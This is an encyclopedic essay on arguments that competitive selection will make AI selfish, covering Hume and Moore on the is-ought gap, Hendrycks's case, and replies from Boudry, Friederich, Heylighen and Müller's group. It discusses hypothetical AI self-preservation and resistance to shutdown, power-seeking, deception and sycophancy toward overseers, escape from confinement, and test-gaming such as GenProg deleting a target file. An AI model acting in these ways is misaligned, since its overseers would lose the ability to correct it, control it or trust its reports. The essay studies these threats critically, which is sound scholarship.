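# The is-ought gap in arguments that selection will make AI selfish

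## Selection, selfishness and the step from is to ought

The is-ought gap is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from factual premises alone. Philosophers usually trace it to the last paragraph of David Hume's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). It bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because several writers now reason from evolutionary biology to the future of AI. They argue that competition between companies to build and sell AI systems has set off a process like natural selection, which will favour selfish systems. Some of these writers conclude that people should stop this process, while others conclude that people should accept the winners as their successors.

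A short version of the argument runs:

1. Competition favours AI systems that preserve themselves.
2. So self-preserving AI systems will become common.
3. So AI systems will be selfish, in that they will want their own survival above all.
4. So people ought to put an end to the competition.

Every "so" in this list marks an inference. The step from line 1 to line 2 goes from what selection favours to what becomes common. The step from line 2 to line 3 goes from common behaviour to the goals behind it. Line 4 requires a step from facts about selection to a claim about what people ought to do or value.

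Only the step to norms crosses the is-ought gap. The steps to prevalence and to motives go from one factual claim to another, so Hume's point doesn't apply to them. They can still be wrong, as any forecast or diagnosis can, and evidence about AI systems and markets bears on them directly. Someone could also accept lines 1 to 3 and then write "So people ought to make way for the AI systems that win". The facts would be the same, which suggests that the two conclusions differ because of something else.

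### What selection requires

Natural selection, in the broad sense that matters here, is change in a population because its variants differ in how much they multiply and pass on their traits. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, although Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, also offers two new formulations of his own. Lewontin's conditions are these:

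- Variation: individuals in the population differ. Two firms might adapt the same AI model for customer service, one so that it passes difficult callers to a human early, the other so that it holds on to them.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. More businesses might install the version that holds on to callers, because it lets them employ fewer staff.
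- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The successful firm might build next year's version from this year's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), and that version might sell well too.

"Fitness" here means only the rate at which a variant multiplies. A fitter customer-service system is not necessarily better for callers or anyone else.

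Lewontin deliberately kept his three conditions general. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and remarked that a population would evolve just as well if offspring acquired their traits through culture. He also did not specify why some variants do better than others, and he did not require scarcity. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. AI systems can therefore undergo selection without competing for anything or even interacting. The conditions can be met whether a drought or a purchasing manager determines which variant multiplies. The term "blind selection" is narrower and covers only selection in which no agent with foresight chooses among the variants. Much of the dispute about AI is over how blind the process is or will become.

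Meeting the conditions makes change likely but does not settle which trait spreads, as one of Lewontin's examples shows. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues placed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the ordinary type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If the two had started in equal numbers and kept up those rates, the mutant would have outnumbered the ordinary type by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

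The argument that selection will make selfishness common in AI systems depends on an accurate account of their environment. A system that resists being switched off might last longer on a careless customer's servers, but its developer might withdraw it if a safety test revealed that resistance. The claim that competition favours self-preservation could then be true of one selection pressure but false of all of them combined. The Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes, makes this kind of accounting exact. The favoured variant also has to arise before selection can make it common.

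The biologist Richard Dawkins, who made the phrase "selfish gene" famous, wrote that if a man has prospered for years among Chicago gangsters, we can guess that he is tough and quick on the trigger. Some readers took this as a remark about human nature. Dawkins replied in his paper *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that he could equally have chosen a man who had risen to the top of the Church of England. We can infer someone's traits from their success only if we know the environment in which they succeeded. Predicting ruthless AI from competition alone therefore assumes that the competition rewards ruthlessness, as it does among gangsters.

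### What "selfish" can mean

Line 3 of the sample argument depends on a word with several meanings, and some of them have nothing to do with wanting anything.

Replicator selfishness applies to things that multiply by copying, above all genes. A gene is selfish in this sense if its traits lead to more copies of it. Most people take the expression as a metaphor, but Dawkins denied that it was one and insisted that biologists define the word purely by effects. Neither reading implies that genes have desires.

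Behavioural selfishness is acting so as to increase one's own propagation at the expense of others, whatever the motive. Biological altruism is the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* measures the gains and losses in expected offspring, while Dawkins measured them in chances of survival. Both leave out intentions, so Dawkins was willing to call an oak tree altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded neighbouring saplings less.

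Motivational selfishness is having one's own survival, power or copying as an ultimate goal, wanted for its own sake. This is the selfishness asserted in line 3. In everyday speech "selfish" is also a reproach, and this moral sense adds a judgement that the other three senses lack.

A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder shows how these meanings differ. Its behaviour is about as unselfish as an animal's can be. It dies for the hive, though as a sterile worker it would have left no offspring anyway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conduct of such workers "maximally altruistic". But workers are closely related to their queen, and so, as the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Altruistic Behaviors* explains, the queen's offspring pass on the workers' genes indirectly. Genes that dispose workers to defend the hive can spread even though the defenders die, if the defence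 helps enough relatives who carry copies of the same genes. For this reason Dawkins, in *The Selfish Gene*, treats suicidal bees as no exception to the selfishness of genes. As for motives, the bee presumably has no views about its survival or its genes, and it would be strange to judge the bee or its genes morally.

Hume gave the opposite case, harmful behaviour without blame, and he too used an oak. A seed falls from the tree and grows into a sapling that overtops and finally kills its parent. Hume asked what relation is missing here that is present when a child murders a parent. In both cases the offspring destroys what produced it, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked.

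An AI system can also be selfish in one sense and not in another. Suppose programmers download a model a million times because it writes good code. Its weights are selfish in the replicator sense, since they have traits that get them copied. The running system may still be helpful, wanting nothing for itself and doing nothing to promote itself at anyone's expense, much as a bee with selfish genes can sacrifice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes replicators from interactors, the entities that interact as wholes with their environment and so affect which replicators multiply. In this example, the file of weights is the replicator and the running system is the interactor.

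Even when behaviour really is selfish, the inference to a selfish motive can fail. In Dawkins's illustration, a man who catches a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, though he may not know what a differential equation is. Similarly, an AI system that copies itself to another computer before its operator can delete it behaves as if it valued its own survival. It may value its survival, but it may instead be imitating stories about robots from its training text or protecting an unfinished task. These explanations predict different behaviour. Once the task is done, a system that avoided shutdown only to finish it has no reason to keep avoiding shutdown, but a system that values its own survival still does.

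Selection may still produce selfish motives. Dawkins allowed that one might make a good case for feelings akin to human selfishness in elephants, and an animal that wants food and fears predators probably does better than one that does not. But inferring motives from behaviour requires evidence of how the behaviour comes about, as well as evidence that it is common.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. This argument for expecting AI to preserve itself does not depend on selection, so it would apply even to a single AI system with no rivals, ancestors or copies.

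### Hume and Moore on facts and values

Dawkins wrote his 1981 article in answer to the philosopher Mary Midgley, who had read him as recommending egoism. He replied that even if genes had selfish emotions, it would not follow that humans had them too, and that even if he did think humans were fundamentally selfish, it would not follow that he welcomed the idea. His second point concerns the step from facts to norms, and the standard reasons for being wary of that step come from Hume and the philosopher G. E. Moore.

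Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about what "is" and "is not", proving the existence of God or making remarks on human affairs, and then switch without announcement to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. He thought the change was easy to miss and very important. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he asked writers to explain how it could be deduced from other relations "which are entirely different from it". The remark closes a longer argument that reason alone does not reveal right and wrong. If you examine a wilful murder from every angle, he wrote, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but you don't find the vice until you look inward and find a feeling of disapproval. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading was that the paragraph states a thesis of logic,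 often called Hume's Law, that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other interpreters think he meant something narrower, for instance that people cannot first discover virtue and vice without the help of feeling.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argued that "good" names a simple quality that nobody can define by breaking it into parts. He compared it with yellow. Certain vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations are not what anyone means by the word. Similarly, all good things might share some other property, such as being pleasant, but it would be a mistake to think that naming this property defined goodness. Moore called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. His main support was the open-question argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*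 (2005) applies to evolution, among other things. Once we know that something is highly evolved, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good, which we could not do if "highly evolved" and "good" meant the same thing.

People often confuse Hume's point with Moore's, partly because they also use Moore's phrase, "the naturalistic fallacy", for the inference that troubled Hume; PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists that inference as one of three errors that go by the name. On the dominant reading, Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises, while Moore's is mainly about what goodness is. Suppose a writer declares that "good" simply means "able to outcompete rivals". It then follows that AI systems which outcompete people are good, so a critic should attack the definition, as Moore did. Another writer might define nothing and go straight from "AI will replace us"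 to "we should let it", which is the unexplained step from "is" to "ought" that Hume described. The two philosophers also disagreed about morality itself, since Hume traced moral distinctions to sentiment, whereas Moore held that moral judgements are true or false whatever anyone feels. Later philosophers have disputed both men's arguments.

In the next chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore criticised the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer for arguing at length that certain conduct was more evolved and then claiming to have shown that it had ethical sanction. Moore pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. If the earth gradually cooled, a species we think far lower than ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain that outcome equally well.

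An argument about selection can still support a norm if it includes a value premise, a statement of what is good or required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* recommends reading "X is pleasant, therefore X is good" charitably, as leaving out the premise "Whatever is pleasant is good". Line 4 of the sample argument benefits from the same kind of reading. Its author probably assumes that people ought to prevent AI systems from pursuing their own survival at human expense, and that ending the competition would work without requiring too great a sacrifice. Someone who wants people to give way to the AI systems that win the competition needs a different premise, perhaps that the most capable beings ought to inherit the future. Few readers will ask for a defence of the first author's value premise, but many will want one for the second author's, and no result in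 evolutionary biology supplies it.

Moore thought the theory of evolution could help ethics only in a modest way, by helping to show what people can attain and by what means. Similarly, someone who already wants AI systems that serve people has good reason to ask which kinds of competition would produce them.

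## The case that selection will make AI selfish

In the earliest version of this argument, competition produces machines that serve people, but people lose their supremacy anyway. Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, suggested that usefulness to man had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals. Butler thought that machines would eventually rule the earth, but not that they would be selfish. They would feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they would treat people as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their offspring. He still called for every machine to be destroyed.

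It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he said the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* only showed how one can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity. The next writer to take up the idea, the economist Alfred Marshall, did not assume that selection would make machines selfish. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such speculation, he imagined in about 1867 a machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself, and suggested that natural selection might give its descendants sympathy and moral character.

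By the end of the twentieth century, the idea had become a serious forecast. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve. They expected evolution to be very fast, because designers, and later the organisms themselves, could deliberately rewrite the genetic material and pass on the improvements. They also expected economic and political pressure to make these organisms at least as sophisticated as humans, and the two might then compete. But people would shape the organisms' "innate drives" at the outset, and organisms built for war might be far more hostile than those built for productive work.

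### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was more definite about which traits would win. The core of his *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) is an argument with two premises:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development is not one of the exceptions.
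3. So the most influential AI agents (systems that pursue goals with some independence) will probably be selfish.

He adds that if such agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. He wants people to prevent this, but the three lines contain no claims about what anyone ought to do, so the is-ought gap is no objection to them.

The "may" in the first premise limits what the argument can establish. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that natural selection will dominate AI development and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that selfish agents will prevail. The argument then supports a 40 per cent chance of selfish AI, and anyone who thinks selfish AI is more likely than that needs other reasons. Hendrycks's lecture slides of the same title open with the stronger claim that natural selection "will dominate", but return to "may" in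 the numbered premises.

Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will operate on AI. He expects variation because he thinks there will be many AI agents instead of a single supreme one. Individuals will adapt a general model to their own needs, armies will want agents for defence, and companies will want agents that make money. A group of different models also tends to be more accurate than any one of them, and a single fault is less likely to bring down a varied population.

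He thinks heredity, which he calls retention, is an easy condition to meet. Developers copy and modify models, and one model can learn by imitating another. Even a team that trains a model from scratch usually reuses designs, data and training environments that have worked before. He requires only that each version somewhat resemble the last. That is enough for selection to have some effect, though it may be small. If a trait mostly disappears whenever a company retrains its model, the success of this year's version does little to spread it.

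The remaining condition is that some variants multiply faster than others. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (*Time*, 2023) gives the example of algorithms that recommend posts and videos. Platforms keep and refine the algorithms that hook users and discontinue those that don't.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations, not how long they take. A human generation lasts decades, but several AI generations might fit into a few minutes, so millions or billions could pass within a human lifetime. This assumes that agents modify or copy themselves without waiting for anyone. If a company has to train and safety-test each new version, a generation lasts at least as long as that takes.

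### Which traits should win

Hendrycks relies largely on an argument about side-constraints, the limits an agent must respect while it pursues a goal, to predict the direction of change. In his example, one company tells its agent to plan a marketing campaign and never break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, or to risk breaking it when the profits would exceed the fines. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but it has an advantage when breaking the law would be profitable.

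The logic is sound if the agent judges its options correctly, since the best choice from a longer list cannot be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. Suppose an agent can gain $10,000 by cheating on a deal, but will lose the gain and pay a $100,000 fine if caught. If the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, cheating gains $4,500 on average. If it is 10 per cent, cheating loses $1,000 on average. When the true chance is 10 per cent, an agent that knows this will behave honestly and do as well as its stricter rival, while one that believes the chance is 5 per cent will cheat and fall behind.

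Customers may also prefer the stricter agent. A bank that would share liability for an agent's crimes has reason to pay extra for an agent that will not commit them. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where violations are lucrative and hard to detect. He limits it this way in the *Time* article when he writes about firms that steal trade secrets or deceive regulators.

The 2023 paper names several traits that could help an AI system to spread:

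- Usefulness. People adopt products that serve them, and suppliers keep improving what sells.
- The mere appearance of usefulness. An agent can spread by convincing its owner that it is worth more than it is. In training, people can reward a model only for what they believe to be true, which may teach it sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.
- Self-preservation. An operator is more likely to deactivate a system that is easy to do without than one on which daily operations depend. An agent could make itself hard to replace, or argue that an accessible off-switch makes it less reliable.
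- Power-seeking. An agent with more resources and influence can do more for its creator, which encourages others to adopt it. It might also pressure people into keeping it.

He also mentions deception and charm, since people may hesitate to delete a system that begs them not to or that imitates a dead relative.

The first item on the list is good for people, and the next only imitates it. Which of them spreads further depends on how well buyers can tell them apart, so this part of the forecast is about buyers. The argument about self-preservation has a different problem. Hendrycks writes that an AI which does not preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate, but someone else may propagate it. A company can retire a model and build the next one from its weights, and a model that doesn't resist being retired may leave more descendants than one that does. He concedes something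 similar in an appendix, where he explains that selfish individuals may do best by handing power to their offspring, or even by dying for their relatives.

### Fitness convergence

So far these traits could all be means to some other end, such as finishing a task. Hendrycks also describes how propagation could become the end itself. Suppose that some AI systems can edit their own code, and with it their values. A system that cares about beauty, pleasure or friendship will put some of its effort into them, which leaves less for spreading. A system that has rewritten itself to value only its own fitness can put all its effort into spreading. Over time the second kind displaces the first, until the AI systems that remain competitive all have fitness as their main goal. Hendrycks calls this fitness convergence, in contrast to instrumental convergence, in which survival is only a means.

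Fitness convergence is the paper's clearest route from selection to selfish motives, but most systems would have a reason not to edit themselves to value only fitness. A system that wants to cure diseases, for example, should expect such a version of itself to cure fewer of them. An error or a reckless owner could still produce the first fitness maximiser, but it would then have to outcompete systems that pursue growth as a means to other goals. A patient system could gather resources as ruthlessly as any rival and start on its cures once it was secure. It would fall behind only because of any resources it used on cures while the competition lasted. Convergence is most plausible if the competition never lets up and small differences in effort decide which systems survive.

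Humans are a difficult precedent for this argument, because natural selection has acted on our ancestors for billions of years and people still use contraception and value many things besides fitness. Hendrycks could reply that people cannot rewrite their own values. He also says only that we "may see" fitness convergence.

### Why reciprocity and moral reasoning might not protect people

Natural selection has also produced a good deal of cooperation, so Hendrycks has to explain why AI systems would not cooperate with people. One mechanism is reciprocity, which can be direct (helping another who is likely to return the favour) or indirect (helping to gain a reputation that will bring help from others). Both can make cooperation worthwhile even for the selfish, but only if the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems might find it worthwhile to reciprocate with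 people while the two are about equally capable, but would gain little from it once they were far ahead. He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AI systems could go on reciprocating with one another, leaving people out. He also expects kin and group selection to favour cooperation among AIs over cooperation with people.

Butler's machines were kind to people because they needed them, a need that Hendrycks expects to disappear. Butler also thought the machines would depend on us only until they could reproduce by themselves. Both writers agree that mutual need protects the weaker party while it lasts. That need does not end as soon as people become less capable than AI systems. People who own the data centres, or who can cut off the electricity, still have something to offer an AI system that outperforms them at every intellectual task. Reciprocity therefore depends on how long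 people keep control of things that AI systems need.

A more hopeful view is that very intelligent systems would work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks replies that this guarantees our safety only if three things are all true: moral claims can be true or false and reason can discover which; the true ones are good for humans when AIs apply them; and AIs that know about morality will act on it. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about one in three.

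He spends most of his effort on the second claim. An AI that believed it should maximise total pleasure might replace humans with beings that produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. An AI that followed Kant would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but would not have to care whether they flourished. An AI that followed the philosopher John Rawls would adopt the rules people would choose without knowing their own place in society, but it might leave humans out of the agreement, as humans leave out cows. On the third claim, people often know what is right and do something else.

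This is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence to bring safety automatically, but it doesn't show that AI systems will lack moral motives. A system might learn to care about people from its training, as children learn from their parents, whether or not there are moral truths for reason to discover. Hendrycks himself considers an artificial conscience, a component that blocks harmful actions, one of the more promising safeguards.

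### What "selfish" means in the argument

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour by its effect on propagation, whatever the intention. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. The fluke does this without malice. In the appendix he explains that he means the propagation of information, not wellbeing. On that view, an AI that makes sacrifices for similar AIs may still count as selfish, like a bee that dies for its hive. He therefore uses "selfish" in two senses, behavioural and replicator, and neither implies a selfish motive.

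The definition of selfishness is broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. By that standard, the power loom was selfish towards handloom weavers. Broadening the definition makes it easier to show that selfish AI will spread, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming.

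In the introduction to the paper, however, Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish and continues, "In other words, they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The two claims are not equivalent. Suppose a coding assistant wants above all to help the people it works for, and companies adopt it because it is so helpful, then lay off their programmers. The assistant is selfish by his definition, but it is strongly motivated to cooperate with humans. Hendrycks moves from his definition to a claim about motives without giving an argument here.

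Perhaps he meant only that AI systems would have no incentive to cooperate. He deliberately simplified the paper for a wide audience, and this reading fits what he says about reciprocity. But it makes the claim true only once people have nothing useful left to give or withhold, and it fits badly with passages in which AI agents "purposefully" manipulate their overseers. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich take him to be predicting instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. The same ambiguity appears in *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an online AI safety textbook. It puts "selfish" in quotation marks but describes such systems as "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction", which could describe either how they arose or what they want.

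Much of the argument still holds if we distinguish the different senses of "selfish". If selection is strong and favours behaviour that helps AI spread but harms people, that behaviour will tend to become common. If it became common enough, people could come to depend on systems they cannot safely switch off, even if neither people nor the AI systems wanted that outcome.

But an AI that is selfish only in its effects, and not in its motives, is not an adversary. It resembles the radiation from a nuclear meltdown, which Hendrycks contrasts with a selfish AI because radiation spreads without trying to spread or planning its way around containment. If a regulator requires a working off-switch, the AI will not scheme to remove it, though its manufacturer might lobby against the rule. Scheming requires goals, but they need not be selfish. For example, an agent ordered to raise profits has reason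 to hide a crime from inspectors. This danger comes from instrumental convergence. Selection could add to it by spreading agents that are good at pursuing goals, since customers want such agents.

### How certain the conclusion is

Hendrycks does not hold all his claims with equal confidence.

| Claim | His wording | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will undergo natural selection | "assured given basic conditions" | Variation, retention and differences in fitness |
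| Selection on them will be strong | "plausible" | Fast adaptation, many different AIs or intense competition |
| AI systems will be selfish | "likely" | Strong selection that rewards selfish behaviour |
| AI values will converge on fitness | "we may see" it | Systems that edit their own values, under unrelenting competition |
| Humanity will lose control | "could" happen | Selfish agents more intelligent than people |

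Only the first claim is close to certain given its premises. Hendrycks thinks his approach has the advantage of making the risk from AI a question of degree, since selection will be present and we need only ask how strong it is. But Lewontin's conditions guarantee only that there will be some selection, which need not favour selfishness. In his slides, Hendrycks calls some amount of misalignment (a mismatch between what AI systems do and what people want from them) "inevitable given natural selection", but this relies on the further premise that misaligned behaviour gives AI systems a competitive advantage.

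Hendrycks says the argument would fail if altruistic AIs turned out to be the fittest, or if humans forever controlled which AIs are fittest, but he thinks both are unlikely by default. He also accepts that selection might be too weak to matter, but says that a critic who thinks so must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones and that they will face little competition. A critic who doubts that selection favours selfishness need not argue any of this. If buyers could recognise trustworthy systems and insisted on them, stronger competition would spread trustworthiness faster.

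Competition might also end. Hendrycks imagines a well-meaning laboratory that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply, removing the incentive for anyone else to develop a rival, but he considers this highly improbable. Companies and governments could instead agree to stop racing, which he urges them to do. He also considers the possibility that people will go on choosing the AI systems they want. He answers that people under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

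## The case that AI is bred by people, and the reply that control may fail

Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Many breeds have nevertheless become meek and obedient, because people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least keep it from breeding. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks. Since selection can also produce obedient animals, Lewontin's conditions alone don't show that selection will make AI selfish.

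They call this kind of selection domestication, which means that people control which individuals reproduce. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems clearly meet it. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own go feral, and AI systems would do the same if they began to copy themselves without supervision.

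Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders selected some fighting dogs for viciousness. An army that develops the deadliest targeting systems it can and chooses which ones to build again has also domesticated them. The argument is therefore only that the traits of domesticated AI depend on what its breeders want.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions can be met to different degrees, so Boudry and Friederich use a finer tool, the Darwinian space, which Godfrey-Smith developed in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. A Darwinian space has several dimensions, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Paradigm cases of natural selection, such as a population of wild animals, lie in one region of the space, and marginal cases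 lie further from it. Most computer viruses are marginal because they multiply without varying.

Boudry and Friederich place AI development well away from the paradigm cases:

| Dimension | Paradigm case in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs from scratch |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely engineers, who can partly predict the effects |
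| Inheritance | Vertical, from a few parents | Also horizontal, since companies borrow from one another |
| Selection | Blind | People with some foresight |

Horizontal inheritance passes features between lineages. If a company can add a rival's best feature to its own model within a month, the feature spreads without the rival's models having to displace any others. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection is somewhat weaker in these conditions. But horizontal inheritance can also speed evolution up, so a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily slower or safer. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking in genes that a different lineage has already evolved, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how an AI system might similarly find and incorporate code that helps it to replicate.

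The last row of the table matters most to whether AI becomes selfish, as Boudry and Friederich recognise. Even if all the variation in a litter were random, a breeder who kept only the gentlest puppies would end up with gentle dogs.

### Two senses of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two senses of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal sense to show that AI systems will undergo it. He then predicts that they will be selfish on the grounds that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, but that generalisation is about blind selection. The minimal sense covers both the breeding that produced spaniels and the blind selection that produced wolves, so AI systems could meet it and resemble either.

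Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection in an appendix, where he says that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology, and that artificial selection does not easily thwart natural selection. A farmer who breeds wheat for yield cannot stop natural selection from also favouring plants that resist the local fungus. This is true, but it shows only that human choice is one pressure among several. To predict selfishness, Hendrycks also has to show that the other pressures favour it and outweigh human choice.

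His argument about competition is meant to do this. He claims that competition will force breeders who want safe AI to choose competitive AI instead. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition rewards whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, and that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. They concede that general-purpose AI can fail in more ways than a reactor and that its makers understand it less well. But breeders chose among plants and animals for millennia without knowing any genetics, and their choices were still not blind, though they did get some unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

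### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems have no drive to preserve themselves. Organisms must constantly rebuild themselves from food and energy, or they die. Natural selection has therefore given them internal substitutes for itself, which Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors. For example, an animal's distaste for bitterness makes it spit out a berry that might otherwise poison it. Together, these mechanisms make up an organism's values, and all of them ultimately serve its survival and reproduction.

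A language model does not rebuild itself, and if the electricity failed it would stop. Its goals come from its users. People keep the AI systems that satisfy them, and training works similarly within a single model, by strengthening the responses they approve of. Heylighen concludes that this selection makes AI submissive or sycophantic, the opposite of selfish. He doesn't find that wholly reassuring, because chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions, and some people have killed themselves.

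Those cases show that a system can please users without serving their interests. A chatbot that attracts customers by confirming their delusions spreads by harming them, so it behaves selfishly even if its manner is submissive.

Heylighen's stronger claim, that AI has no motive to resist people, has to answer the argument from instrumental convergence. He argues that the real world contains too many interacting possibilities for any system to calculate which actions best serve a fixed goal. But an agent doesn't need to find the best action to work out that it can't finish a job once it is switched off.

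### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give the most detailed reply to Boudry and Friederich in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. They accept that breeding differs from blind selection, but doubt that people will remain the breeders. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple things.

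One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. In it, short computer programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions and let random errors alter the copies. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts that resisted these parasites appeared later, as did hyperparasites that exploited the parasites.

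Nobody had told the programs in Tierra to exploit one another, and none of them wanted anything. Tierra therefore supports the claim that blind selection can make selfish behaviour common, but it gives no evidence about motives and little about how often such behaviour would arise when people do the selecting.

Selection by people can also go wrong. adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson* contrasts Tierra's parasites with the work of GenProg, a tool that repairs software by trying random changes and keeping those that pass a test. When researchers applied it to a sorting program, the test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. Another test compared a program's output with a target file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program received a perfect score. The researchers fully controlled reproduction,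 but they were breeding for high scores, which programs could get without working correctly.

Müller and colleagues think that some current techniques are moving from breeding towards an ecosystem. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, tests that version and adds it to the archive if it is useful. Since the agents are programs for writing code, later agents can become better at making improvements.

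Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people still determine which of these agents have offspring. The agents reproduce if they do well on two sets of programming problems that people chose, and none reproduces in the wild. This is a fair objection to treating the system as an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine automatically produces variants and runs the tests, but people choose what to test for. It would be closer to Tierra if its agents also had to find their own computers to run on.

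### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is misleading for another reason. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger ears, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

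Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance or self-preservation must come from either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that greater ability need not bring a desire to dominate, but a chess program can use its ability only to play chess. An agent that is good at finding security flaws could use the same skill on the computer that confines it if it had a reason to, and a badly specified task might give it one. Breeding for general ability therefore makes an unwanted motive more dangerous, even if it doesn't create the motive.

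Breeders can also select for tameness, as they did with dogs, and AI developers can select for obedience along with intelligence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say this will be difficult because controllability trades off against usefulness. The size of the trade-off probably varies a good deal. An assistant that asks permission before every payment is easier to control but slower, whereas one that stops when told to loses very little usefulness.

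### Many breeders

Boudry and Friederich's view that people breed AI seems to fit a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Müller and colleagues object that this view assumes central control, which does not exist for models with open weights. To them, the spread of these models looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Anyone can download and modify them, so users, hobbyists and competitors all help determine which variants multiply.

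Boudry replies that most domestication had no central programme either. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices, often with no thought of changing the breed. Their tastes differed, so they produced many kinds of dog. Boudry expects the variety of AI users to make it similarly less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

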